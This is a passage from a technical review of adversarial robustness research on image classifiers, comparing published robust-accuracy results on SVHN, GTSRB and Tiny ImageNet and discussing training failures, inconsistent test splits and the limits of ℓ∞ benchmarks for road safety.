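SVHN has the same ten labels as MNIST, but its digits come from Google Street View photographs of house numbers. Yuval Netzer and colleagues released the dataset in 2011. Each image is a small colour crop around one digit. Neighbouring digits often show at the sides, so an image labelled 3 may also contain parts of a 1 and a 7. Many digits are blurred, and typeface, colour and lighting vary between images.

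Low digits are more common in house numbers than high ones, so the classes differ in size. The training set has 13,861 ones and only 4,659 nines, and ones make up 19.6% of the test set. A network that answers "1" to every image therefore has a robust accuracy of 19.6% at any radius, about twice the accuracy of a constant answer on CIFAR-10.

The "extra" digits are generally easier to read than the training digits. Some papers also train on them, with or without their labels, so their results aren't comparable with those of networks trained only on the standard training set.

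Most SVHN papers discussed here use an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, as on CIFAR-10. SVHN therefore combines MNIST's labels with CIFAR-10's image format and attack radius, which helps to separate the effect of the labels from that of the images. On MNIST, Melis and colleagues' networks scored above 98.5% under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 0.1, more than three times the SVHN radius. SVHN scores are close to CIFAR-10's even though SVHN has the same labels as MNIST, so the difference between MNIST and SVHN must come mainly from the images.

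### The gap between clean and robust accuracy

Wang and colleagues report results for SVHN and CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. All the networks below are WRN-28-10s except the CIFAR-10 network trained without generated data, which is a WRN-34-10. The networks trained with generated data used the same batch size and number of epochs on both datasets.

| Generated images | SVHN: clean | SVHN: AutoAttack | Gap | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: AutoAttack | Gap |
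|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.87% | 56.83% | 36.0 | 85.36% | 56.17% | 29.2 |
| 1 million, older generator | 94.39% | 61.09% | 33.3 | 87.33% | 60.73% | 26.6 |
| 1 million, EDM | 95.19% | 61.85% | 33.3 | 91.43% | 63.96% | 27.5 |
| 50 million, EDM | 95.56% | 64.01% | 31.6 | 92.27% | 67.17% | 25.1 |

In every row, the gap between clean and robust accuracy is about six or seven points wider on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. Without generated data, this is almost entirely because clean accuracy is higher on SVHN, since the two robust accuracies differ by less than a point. With EDM's images, SVHN also has the lower robust accuracy. Without generated data, the attack causes the model to misclassify 39% of the images it had classified correctly on SVHN and 34% on CIFAR-10.

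Low contrast may partly explain why SVHN is hard to make robust. At 8/255, an attacker can darken a pale digit by 8 brightness steps and lighten its background by 8, which erases any outline with a contrast of 16 steps or less. MNIST's strokes differ from their background by nearly the full 255 steps. But erasure explains errors on only the faintest house numbers, and an attack can cause many errors without erasing the digit.

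With one million generated images, replacing the older generator with EDM added 3.2 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 0.8 on SVHN. Wang and colleagues filtered the generated images for CIFAR-10 but not for SVHN, which may account for some of the difference.

### Runs that end in a constant classifier

Adversarial training on SVHN sometimes produces a network that gives every image the same label. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) compares several ways to reduce the computation adversarial training requires. One method, "AT for Free", uses each backward pass to update both the attack and the network's weights. At ℓ∞ radius 12/255, all five of its SVHN runs ended with 18.50% accuracy on both clean and attacked images, which is about what a network would score by labeling every test image "1".

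At 8/255, the same method's five runs averaged 75.34% on clean images and 43.16% under PGD, with standard deviations of 28.4 and 12.3 points. These figures almost exactly match what one constant classifier and four ordinary runs at about 89.6% and 49.3% would give. If that is what happened, none of the five networks performed close to the published averages. The average PGD accuracy is four points below the 47.28% for training with two-step PGD, but the four successful runs would have been about two points above it.

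A likely explanation is that, early in training, a network can have a lower loss under attack if it ignores the image. A network that only reproduces the class frequencies has a cross-entropy loss of about 2.24 on SVHN, and no attack can raise it. A network that has just begun to use the image can have a higher loss, because the attack exploits its half-learned features. Training can reduce this loss by making the network respond less to the image. Mądry and colleagues' very small networks failed in the same way, but a ResNet-18 is easily large enough to learn robust features on SVHN.

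### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can fail in a different way, which *Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named catastrophic overfitting. The paper showed that FGSM training could work on CIFAR-10 if each attack started from a random point within the radius. At ℓ∞ 8/255, without extra data, 12 minutes of this training gave 46.06% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. Training with seven-step PGD gave 50.69% in 69 minutes. But when the FGSM step was too large, robust accuracy fell to zero.

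The collapse is sudden. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked a ResNet-18 during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so the network now resisted only the attack it was trained on.

FGSM finds the worst alteration only if the loss is close to linear within the radius. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this by comparing the gradient at an image x with the gradient at a random nearby point x + η:

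$$\text{gradient alignment} = \cos\left(\nabla_x L(x),\; \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\right)$$

A value of 1 means the gradients point the same way, and a value near 0 means they are almost unrelated. During the collapse, average alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The gradient at the image then barely helped FGSM find where the loss was high, so training continued on harmless alterations.

The same collapse occurred even in a network that Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with a single layer of four filters. Afterward, one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise, and setting it to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

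Wong and colleagues thought random starts helped by making the training attacks more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting PGD to alterations that move every pixel value by the full radius. Training on these gave 50.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD, so variety was not essential. They argue that a random start helps because it shortens the average alteration, and the linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. With early stopping, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 did about as well as the random-start version (45.35% and 45.60%).

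On SVHN, the random start was not enough. The results below are for a ResNet-18 trained for 15 epochs without extra data or early stopping, and tested on 1,000 test images using 50-step PGD with 10 restarts. Each figure averages five runs.

| Training | Clean, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Clean, 12/255 | PGD, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 91.40% | 0.04% | 88.74% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 95.38% | 0.00% | 94.70% | 0.00% |
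| FGSM with GradAlign | 92.36% | 42.08% | 88.54% | 24.04% |
| Two-step PGD | 92.68% | 47.28% | 92.74% | 14.30% |
| Two-step PGD with GradAlign | 92.46% | 47.02% | 87.14% | 31.26% |
| Ten-step PGD | 91.92% | 52.08% | 84.52% | 38.32% |

The random-start method scored 0.00% on SVHN at 8/255 but 45.10% on CIFAR-10. All the methods performed about equally well up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10, but only up to 4/255 on SVHN. The failure can't be detected from clean accuracy. The collapsed random-start network had a clean accuracy of 95.38%, higher than any of the robust networks and close to the 96.00% of a network with ordinary training.

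### GradAlign and ZeroGrad

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as gradient alignment falls, which keeps FGSM informative. It prevented the collapse on SVHN, but at 8/255 it was still 10 points behind ten-step PGD, compared with 2.5 points on CIFAR-10. At 12/255 on SVHN, its 24.04% was only 5.5 points above a constant classifier. Andriushchenko and Flammarion chose the penalty's strength using the test sets, so GradAlign's scores may be slightly optimistic. It also made training about three times slower than plain FGSM.

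*ZeroGrad* (Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues, 2021) attributes the collapse to the smallest gradient entries. FGSM uses only each entry's sign, so it moves a pixel value with almost no influence on the loss as far as the most important one. A slight change in the weights can flip the sign of such a small entry and reverse the pixel's movement. The paper reports an unusually large weight change in the same epoch as the collapse, but this does not show which caused the other.

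Their first method, ZeroGrad, sets the smallest gradient entries to zero before taking the FGSM step. Zeroing 35% of the entries was enough on CIFAR-10, but SVHN needed 70%. They suggest SVHN needs more because much of a house-number image is background. Their second method, MultiGrad, computes gradients at three random points and keeps only the entries that have the same sign at all three.

On SVHN at ℓ∞ 8/255, with a ResNet-18, Golgooni and colleagues report accuracy under PGD of 39.42% for ZeroGrad, 43.66% for MultiGrad and 42.08% for GradAlign. MultiGrad's 1.6-point lead over GradAlign could easily come from the choice of epoch alone. Golgooni and colleagues tested their own networks at the epoch with the best validation accuracy, but their GradAlign figures match Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results without early stopping, including the standard deviations. Golgooni and colleagues'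 random-start FGSM scored 38.73%, while Andriushchenko and Flammarion's scored zero, because Golgooni and colleagues used a shorter step and probably also because they chose the best epoch.

On SVHN, AutoAttack lowered ZeroGrad's accuracy to 30.07% and MultiGrad's to 38.20%. Golgooni and colleagues present their AutoAttack results as evidence against gradient masking. That is reasonable for CIFAR-10, where ZeroGrad's accuracy was about four points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. On SVHN the difference was more than nine points, which suggests that PGD missed many adversarial examples.

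Ordinary adversarial training shows a similar pattern. Yan (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms*, trained ResNet-18s with ten-step PGD at ℓ∞ 8/255 and tested the final networks with increasingly strong attacks:

| Dataset | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 50.35% | 45.81% | 40.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.62% | 44.72% | 44.00% |

SVHN has the higher score under the weakest attack but the lower one under the strongest. Yan ran only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, on 2,000 images, so the last column is less precise, but the drop on SVHN is too large to be sampling error. An SVHN result measured only with 20-step PGD could be ten points too high.

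### Robust accuracy that peaks early

Robust accuracy on SVHN often peaks early and then declines. Golgooni and colleagues saw this with ZeroGrad and could not explain it, though MultiGrad's accuracy declined less. The decline is gradual, unlike catastrophic overfitting, and it also occurs in training with many-step attacks, as robust overfitting does on CIFAR-10.

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-18s on SVHN and CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at ℓ∞ 8/255. The SVHN network's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.83% at its best epoch to 39.77% at its last, and the CIFAR-10 network's fell from 47.35% to 41.42%. Clean accuracy rose slightly in both cases.

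Which method scores higher can depend on the epoch the researchers report. The table shows Dong and colleagues' AutoAttack results on SVHN beside Yan's results under 100-step PGD. Both distillation methods train a network partly on the predictions of networks trained earlier. CAS and CIFS each adjust how strongly a network's internal features respond.

| Study | Training | Best epoch | Last epoch |
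|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Ordinary adversarial training | 47.83% | 39.77% |
| Dong and colleagues | Earlier distillation method | 47.88% | 46.46% |
| Dong and colleagues | Their own distillation method | 50.58% | 50.09% |
| Yan | Ordinary adversarial training | 47.59% | 45.81% |
| Yan | CAS | 46.39% | 43.75% |
| Yan | CIFS | 48.36% | 47.49% |

The earlier distillation method beats ordinary adversarial training by 6.7 points at the last epoch and by 0.05 at the best. It prevents most of the decline after the best epoch but doesn't raise the peak. Dong and colleagues' own method does both. CIFS, which Yan proposed, leads by 1.68 points at the last epoch and 0.77 at the best. Comparing one method's best epoch with another's last can reverse their ranking. CAS is worse than ordinary training at both epochs, but its best epoch beats ordinary training's last.

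### Settings that can decide a comparison

Two of the three common remedies for unstable training on SVHN are early stopping and a lower learning rate, which makes each weight update smaller. Dong and colleagues and Yan both started at 0.01 on SVHN and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion lowered their maximum rate from 0.3 to 0.05. A lower rate isn't always necessary, since Wang and colleagues used TRADES with an initial rate of 0.2 on every dataset. The clean-image term in TRADES may help, because it rewards the model for recognising unaltered digits regardless of the attack.

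The third remedy is to raise the training radius gradually, so that the network can learn to recognise digits before the attack reaches full strength. Andriushchenko and Flammarion increased the radius from zero to its full value over the first five of their 15 epochs to avoid constant classifiers. AT for Free still failed at 12/255 with this schedule.

Either remedy can make a comparison misleading if it is applied to only one method. Suppose a researcher tunes the learning rate for a new method but runs the older one at its CIFAR-10 setting. If the older method then produces a constant classifier, the new one wins by 30 points or more even if it is no better. The problem is harder to notice when only one run in five fails, because the result looks like a mediocre average with a large standard deviation.

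Training code copied from CIFAR-10 can also cause problems because it normally mirrors images at random. This is harmless for animals and vehicles, but not for all digits. A mirrored 0 or 8 usually remains recognizable, but a mirrored 3 is no longer a digit and a mirrored 2 can look like a 5. The network then has to learn some 5-like shapes as 2s and some 2-like shapes as 5s, which can lower both clean and robust accuracy on those classes.

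## GTSRB: traffic signs, unequal classes and inconsistent test sets

GTSRB, the German traffic-sign dataset, consists of small outdoor photographs of printed symbols, as SVHN does. But many of its 43 classes differ from one another far more than digits do. A stop sign is a red octagon, most warning signs are white triangles with a red border, and a "keep right" sign is a white arrow on a blue disc. A person would not confuse these signs after any alteration of 8/255.

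The eight speed-limit signs, from 20 to 120 km/h, are much more alike. Each is a white disc with a red ring, and they differ only in the black number. They make up 4,170 of the 12,630 test images, or 33%. At the usual input size of 32 × 32 pixels, a digit is only a few pixels wide. *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness* (Feng, Feng and Prakash, 2020) shows attacks that erased the number on a speed-limit sign, and suggests that such images could mislead a person too. Nobody appears to have counted how many test images this affects, so the highest robust accuracy a careful person could reach on GTSRB is unknown.

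Resizing also helps the attacker. The smallest photographs are 15 × 15 pixels, and enlarging one to 32 × 32 increases the number of pixels from 225 to 1,024. The attacker alters the resized image, so the alterations can contain finer detail than the camera recorded.

### Thirty photographs of each sign

Stallkamp and colleagues took the images from video they recorded while driving. They kept 30 frames of each sign, which grew larger from frame to frame as the car approached. The 51,840 images therefore show only 1,728 physical signs, 421 of them in the test set. They put all the images of a sign in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the two sets would not be independent.

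Some researchers undo this precaution by drawing a new test set at random from the training images, usually leaving 31,367 for training and 7,842 for testing. On average, 23 of the other 29 photographs of the sign in a test image are then in the training set, and practically every test image has at least one there. A network can do well by recognising that particular sign, with its scratches and background, without learning what the class looks like, so both clean and robust accuracy will probably be too high.

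Even the official test set is less informative than its size suggests. At a robust accuracy of 85%, a sample of 12,630 independent images would have a standard error of about 0.3 points. If a model always classified either all 30 photographs of a sign correctly under attack or none of them, the test would in effect have 421 cases and a standard error of 1.7 points. The true standard error lies between these two values.

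### Several benchmarks under one name

Papers that report results "on GTSRB" have used at least five procedures:

| Procedure | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Official split | 39,209 | 12,630 |
| Official split with validation images set aside | 34,799 (plus 4,410 for validation) | 12,630 |
| Random split of the training images | 31,367 | 7,842 |
| Classes enlarged to equal size | 430,000 (10,000 per class) | 12,630 |
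| Dark images removed | fewer than 39,209 | fewer than 12,630 |

The validation split seems harmless. It has 4,410 images, exactly 147 × 30, as we would expect if it kept each sign's 30 photographs together.

Researchers enlarge the classes by adding rotated, shifted and distorted copies of the original images. This gives every class equal weight in training but doesn't add new signs. The 20 km/h class has 210 original training images, so reaching 10,000 takes nearly 50 versions of each, all showing the same seven physical signs.

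Feng and colleagues dropped every image with an average intensity below 50 on the 0 to 255 scale, which makes the test easier. In a dark photograph, a number and its background may differ by only 10 or 15 brightness steps, so an attacker at 8/255 can erase the number, as with the faintest house numbers in SVHN.

Random mirroring is a worse mistake on GTSRB than on SVHN, because it turns a "keep right" sign into a "keep left" sign with the wrong label. Four pairs of classes mirror each other in this way, and they account for 1,440 test images, or 11% of the test set. "Keep right" has 2,070 training images and "keep left" has 300, so a network trained on both arrows under both labels will tend to predict "keep right" for both. Feng and colleagues mention random mirroring in a passage that also covers their GTSRB training, so it may have affected their results.

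### Robust accuracies between 58% and 87%

Two of the GTSRB results come from research on attribution maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a network's answer. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) and *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (Singh, Kumari and colleagues, 2019) use ordinary adversarial training as a baseline for methods meant to keep these maps stable under small changes to the image. Feng and colleagues used a faster version of adversarial training that reuses adversarial examples from one epoch to the next. In *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023) were interested in unequal classes.

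All results below are for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 (0.031 for Feng and colleagues), and none of the networks was trained on images from outside GTSRB.

| Study | Network | Data | Attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | Enlarged classes | PGD, 40 steps | 98.36% | 87.49% |
| Chen and colleagues | Small ResNet | Enlarged classes, brightness normalised | PGD, 40 steps | 97.59% | 83.24% |
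| Feng and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | Dark images removed | PGD, 40 steps | 92.47% | 78.24% |
| Sow and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Official split | PGD, 20 steps | 88.13% | 59.65% |
| Sow and colleagues | The same | Official split | AutoAttack | 88.13% | 57.83% |

The scores differ greatly even though the dataset, radius and kind of training are nominally the same. The attacks don't explain the differences, because Sow and colleagues had the lowest score even under their weaker attack. Network size doesn't explain them either, since Chen and colleagues' network has only five residual blocks with at most 64 filters each and scored more than 23 points higher than the ResNet-18.

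The remaining explanations are the data and the details of training. Normalising brightness may have made Chen and colleagues' test easier. Suppose a dark photograph has pixel values from 10 to 60, and normalisation stretches them to the full range of 0 to 255. If the attack comes after this step, a change of 8 corresponds to only 1.6 in the original photograph. But Singh and colleagues scored even higher and mention only the usual rescaling by the dataset's mean and standard deviation, so the enlarged classes probably matter too. Training the same network under each procedure would settle the question, but none of these studies did so.

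The high scores on GTSRB also start from a higher baseline than on other datasets, because even undefended networks classify some signs correctly under attack. Under 40-step PGD, Singh and colleagues' undefended network kept 19.9% accuracy on GTSRB, compared with 0% on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Chen and colleagues' undefended network kept 21.05% on GTSRB.

Methods that stabilize attribution maps had somewhat lower robust accuracy than their baselines. Chen and colleagues' two methods scored 75.24% and 77.12%, six to eight points below their baseline, and Singh and colleagues' method scored 84.66%, about three points below its baseline. Singh and colleagues list Chen and colleagues' scores beside their own, but those scores came from a much smaller network.

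Traffic signs use few colours, so something like the rounding that works on MNIST might also help. When Feng and colleagues replaced every colour with the nearest one in a fixed palette, robust accuracy rose from 78.24% to 81.16%. The replacement step has no usable gradient, which is a reason for caution, but the gradient-free Square Attack didn't lower the score on a sample of 500 images. Their own method, which blurs areas without strong edges and then chooses a separate palette for each image, lowered robust accuracy to 73.25%, probably because the blur removed small details that distinguish signs.

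### Attacks in ℓ2 and the lack of a leaderboard

Feng and colleagues also tested their adversarially trained networks with PGD at ℓ2 radius 1.74. The traffic-sign network kept 57.28% accuracy, while a CIFAR-10 network with the same architecture kept 20.15%.

The traffic-sign figure may be several points too high. In 2019, Croce and colleagues compared ℓ2 attacks on three traffic-sign networks: one trained normally, one trained against ℓ2 attacks and one trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Their region-by-region attack gave the lowest robust accuracy for every network at all five radii. PGD from a single starting point overestimated robust accuracy by 3.6 points on average and 16.0 at worst. With 10,000 restarts, PGD still overestimated it by 2.4 points on average and 12.6 at worst.

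The ℓ∞ results look more dependable, though only Sow and colleagues checked theirs with AutoAttack. Their baseline's accuracy on GTSRB was 1.8 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with 4.1 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 11.6 on SVHN with the same architecture and radius. AutoAttack targets nine wrong classes for each image, which is enough to include the other seven speed limits when the image shows a speed-limit sign.

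RobustBench has no GTSRB leaderboard, and no other standard AutoAttack ranking exists for the dataset. A paper that claims the best robust accuracy on GTSRB therefore usually compares its result with those of networks its own authors trained, or with figures copied from papers that prepared the data differently.

### Generated traffic signs

The effect of generated data on traffic signs is less clear. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process* (Ouyang, Xie and Cheng, 2023) reports 78.52% clean and 46.03% robust accuracy without generated images on a dataset labelled "Traffic Signs". Adding images from a standard diffusion model raised these to 86.79% and 56.01%. The paper's own generator, which pushes the images in a batch apart so that classes are easier to distinguish, reached 86.94% and 56.27%. The further 0.26-point gain in robust accuracy is about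 the size of the variation between the paper's three runs.

These may not be GTSRB results. Ouyang and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Houben and colleagues for the dataset, but that paper introduced a related German benchmark for finding signs in full street scenes. Their CIFAR-10 table lists AutoAttack, a radius of 8/255 and a WRN-28-10, but their traffic-sign table gives no attack, radius or network. The improvement of about ten points is good evidence that generated images can help with traffic signs, but the 56% shouldn't be compared with the scores in the table above.

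### How an average hides a rare class

GTSRB's training classes range from 210 to 2,250 images, and its test classes from 60 to 750. The 20 km/h speed limit class has 60 test images, or 0.5% of the total. A network that misclassified all of them could still have a robust accuracy of 99.5%.

The effect can be much larger when several classes fail. Thirteen of the 43 classes have fewer than 100 test images each, and together they have 990. Suppose a network has robust accuracy of 0% on all thirteen and 65% on each of the others. It classifies 65% of the other 11,640 images correctly, so its ordinary robust accuracy over all 12,630 is 59.9%, about what Sow and colleagues' baseline scored under PGD. A reader couldn't tell from this figure that the network fails completely on nearly a third of the classes.

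The alternative is to compute the robust accuracy of each class, r_c, and average over the classes:

$$\text{class-averaged robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{43}\sum_{c=1}^{43} r_c$$

For the same network, this gives 65% × 30/43, or 45.3%. But the class average is noisier. The 60 test images of the 20 km/h limit show just two physical signs, so if an attack succeeds on every photograph of one sign, the class average falls by 1.2 points. It is best to publish both averages and the results for each class.

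Sow and colleagues report a similar measure, robust accuracy on the 30% of classes where it is lowest. With ordinary adversarial training, this was 27.03% under PGD, less than half the overall 59.65%. These classes aren't necessarily the ones with the fewest images. The gap could be due as much to signs looking alike as to some signs being rare, and adversarial training produces large gaps between classes even on balanced datasets.

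Their remedy is to give difficult images more weight in training. The weight of image i depends on its loss under attack, Lᵢ:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(L_i/r)}{\sum_j \exp(L_j/r)}$$

Lowering the constant r makes the weights more unequal. If two images have losses of 2 and 0.5, the first counts 1.16 times as much as the second at r = 10, where training starts. It counts 4.5 times as much at r = 1, and more than three million times as much at r = 0.1, where training ends. The final stage therefore concentrates almost entirely on the images with the highest losses.

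On CIFAR-10, the best version of this method raised robust accuracy on the weakest classes by 12 points under PGD. On GTSRB, the gain was only 1.3 points, to 28.35%, and overall accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 57.83% to 57.70%. Sow and colleagues call the GTSRB improvement considerable, but these numbers don't support that. Two earlier weighting methods did worse than no weighting, with 20.73% and 22.10% on the weakest classes. One possible reason is that heavier weights, like enlarged classes, add no new signs. A network trained on only seven 20 km/h signs may need more of them.

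### What the scores say about road safety

Croce and colleagues, like many others in the field, mention autonomous driving as a reason to care about robustness. Traffic signs seem directly relevant to that concern, but an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 assumes that an attacker can adjust every pixel after the camera has taken the picture, and anyone with that much access to a car's computer could replace the whole image.

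A more realistic attacker would alter the sign itself. A black sticker on a white surface can darken a pixel by 200 brightness steps, 25 times the ℓ∞ limit. If the sticker covers 4 × 4 pixels of a 32 × 32 image, the ℓ2 length of the change is about 5.4, three times the radius that Feng and colleagues used. None of the GTSRB tests described so far covers such a change. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A classifier of American signs gave the wrong label they had chosen in 84.8% of the video frames recorded from a moving car.

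Weather and viewing angle also change images in ways that ℓ∞ training doesn't cover, and such training can make a network worse at handling them. Singh and colleagues tested WRN-28-10s on CIFAR-10 images with simulated disturbances, averaging over five levels of severity:

| Disturbance | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 49.16% | 83.32% |
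| Motion blur | 79.16% | 79.60% |
| Changed brightness | 94.37% | 85.97% |
| Fog | 91.60% | 68.81% |
| Low contrast | 87.63% | 57.86% |

Adversarial training helped greatly with random noise, which alters each pixel a little, but lowered accuracy by 23 points in fog and 30 at low contrast. When an attacker could rotate and shift the images, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was only 6.76%. The images showed animals and vehicles, and results for traffic signs might differ. But a driver is much more likely to meet fog than an ℓ∞ attack, so a GTSRB paper that claims relevance to driving should include a fog test.

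GTSRB images show signs that someone has already located, but a car has to find a sign before it can read it. High robust accuracy on GTSRB therefore doesn't rule out an attack that hides a sign from the car's detector. Robust accuracy also counts dangerous and harmless errors equally, so reading a 50 km/h limit as 80 lowers it as much as confusing two warning signs.

Accuracy on single images doesn't measure how other parts of a car's software can make an attack harder or easier. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Ningfei Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested published physical attacks on the sign-recognition systems of commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but overall they succeeded much less often than earlier research had suggested. A likely reason is that many commercial systems keep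 a sign in memory once they have detected it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a system has to prevent detection throughout the car's approach, whereas a fake sign may need to be detected only briefly.

Defences against stickers and other patches also work differently from ℓ∞ training. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) classifies many copies of an image with different areas covered, chosen so that at least one copy hides the patch completely. If the classifier gives the correct label for a clean image whichever two of these areas are covered, no single patch up to the assumed size can change the final answer. This would suit a stop sign, which remains recognisable when partly hidden, but it would work less well for speed limits, because an area large enough to hide a sticker could also hide the digit that distinguishes 30 from 80.

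## Tiny ImageNet: 200 classes and the hidden use of ImageNet

Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that researchers use most often to train and compare image classifiers. Its makers kept 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and shrank the photographs to 64 × 64 pixels. Each image has 12,288 values, four times as many as in CIFAR-10, but each class has 500 training images, a tenth of CIFAR-10's 5,000.

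Robust accuracy is low on Tiny ImageNet. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) trained PreActResNet-18 networks (a variant of the 18-layer ResNet) with many forms of adversarial training at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, without extra data. Most scored between 12% and 18% under AutoAttack. Another published score at the same radius is 31.30%, but much of the gain comes from ImageNet photographs that are not in Tiny ImageNet.

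### Testing on the validation images

Because the test images have no public labels, researchers test on the 10,000 validation images instead, as *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) and *Comparative Analysis of Lightweight CNNs for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2025) do.

The substitution is harmless as long as nobody also uses those images to make decisions during training. Adversarial training usually involves at least one such decision. Robust overfitting often makes the last epoch a poor choice, so researchers keep the checkpoint (the saved network from one epoch) that did best on some set of images. *Comparative Analysis of Lightweight CNNs* reserves 10% of the training images to choose between models. Wang and colleagues reserve the first 1,024. With so few images they may miss the best checkpoint, but this doesn't inflate their final score. But Tiny ImageNet's training images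 come in one folder per class, so anyone who takes the first 1,024 without shuffling gets only three of the 200 classes.

You and Lee kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD "on the validation set", without saying which images those were. On Tiny ImageNet, that could mean the same images that produced the final score. Suppose 15 late checkpoints are equally good, and any two of them disagree on 6% of the 10,000 images. The luckiest would look about 0.3 points better than it is. That bias isn't negligible, since You and Lee's new loss improved two existing methods by only 0.45 and 0.48 points under AutoAttack, but it would raise the scores both with and without the new loss. The bias does more harm when a researcher tries 20 settings of a new method on these images and only one setting of the old method.

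Tiny ImageNet-C, a test of robustness to simulated image damage, has the same problem. According to *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), it consists of the same validation images with 15 kinds of damage, such as fog and blur, at five levels each. A network selected using the validation images therefore has an advantage on Tiny ImageNet-C too.

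Testing on new photographs would avoid these problems. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018) describes a competition whose organisers expected entrants to train on Tiny ImageNet but collected 5,000 development and test images themselves. They planned to release 500 for development and keep the other 4,500 secret until the end, reserving 500 of those for the final evaluation.

### Similar classes, crowded photographs and chance

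Some errors on Tiny ImageNet may reflect the dataset more than the network. The classes include tabby and Egyptian cats, and golden and Labrador retrievers, but 64 × 64 images keep little of the detail that distinguishes them. Each image has only one label, yet a photograph of dinner may show a dining table, a plate, meat loaf and mashed potato, all of which are classes. A network that answers "plate" when the label is "meat loaf" is counted as wrong even without an attack. When two classes fit an image almost equally well, a very small change to the image can switch the network's answer from one to the other.

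Wrong labels add to the difficulty. For ImageNet, *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) uses a set of about 20,000 validation images for which more than one label can count as correct. Tiny ImageNet seems to have no equivalent set and no measured rate of label errors, so it is unclear how far below 100% a perfect classifier would score.

Chance is another obvious suspect. Random guessing is right 0.5% of the time on Tiny ImageNet and 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. To see how much this matters, we can rescale accuracy so that chance becomes 0% and a perfect score stays at 100%:

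$$\text{corrected accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10, trained with a million generated images and no outside data, scored 63.35% on CIFAR-10 and 23.40% on Tiny ImageNet under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. Correcting for chance lowers these scores to 59.3% and 23.0%. The difference between them shrinks from 40.0 points to 36.3, so chance explains less than a tenth of it. Accuracy under attack can also fall below chance. You and Lee's PreActResNet-18 with ordinary training had 63.27% clean accuracy and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

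Clean accuracy explains far more of the gap in robust accuracy between Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Without generated data, an adversarially trained WRN-28-10 falls from 51.56% on clean Tiny ImageNet images to 21.56% under AutoAttack, a loss of 30.0 points. The WRN-34-10 from the earlier comparison of SVHN and CIFAR-10 loses 29.2 points on CIFAR-10, from 85.36% to 56.17%. Nearly all of the difference in robust accuracy between these two networks is therefore already present on clean images. But the Tiny ImageNet network starts with fewer correct answers, so a similar loss is a larger share of them. The attack overturns 58% of its correct answers, compared with 34% on CIFAR-10.

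### What the generator learned from

Wang and colleagues list four WRN-28-10 models for Tiny ImageNet, all tested with AutoAttack at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. The first and third are from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021), which also reported the 2021 CIFAR-10 record.

| Generated images | Generator trained on | Real images in each batch | Batch size | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
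|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 512 | 400 | 51.56% | 21.56% |
| 1 million, EDM | Tiny ImageNet | 40% | 512 | 400 | 53.62% | 23.40% |
| 1 million, older diffusion model | ImageNet | 30% | 1,024 | 800 | 60.95% | 26.66% |
| 1 million, EDM | ImageNet | 20% | 512 | 400 | 65.19% | 31.30% |

Only the second network follows the rule of the CIFAR-10 experiments, which trained the generator only on the classifier's own training images. Its robust accuracy is 1.84 points above the first network's, and part of that could come from differences between the two teams' training recipes. On CIFAR-10, with the same architecture, batch size and number of epochs, a million generated images added 9.0 points (from 54.37% to 63.35%). Gowal and colleagues gained 0.93 points on CIFAR-10 even from a million extremely blurry images, which they drew at random from a simple statistical fit to each class.

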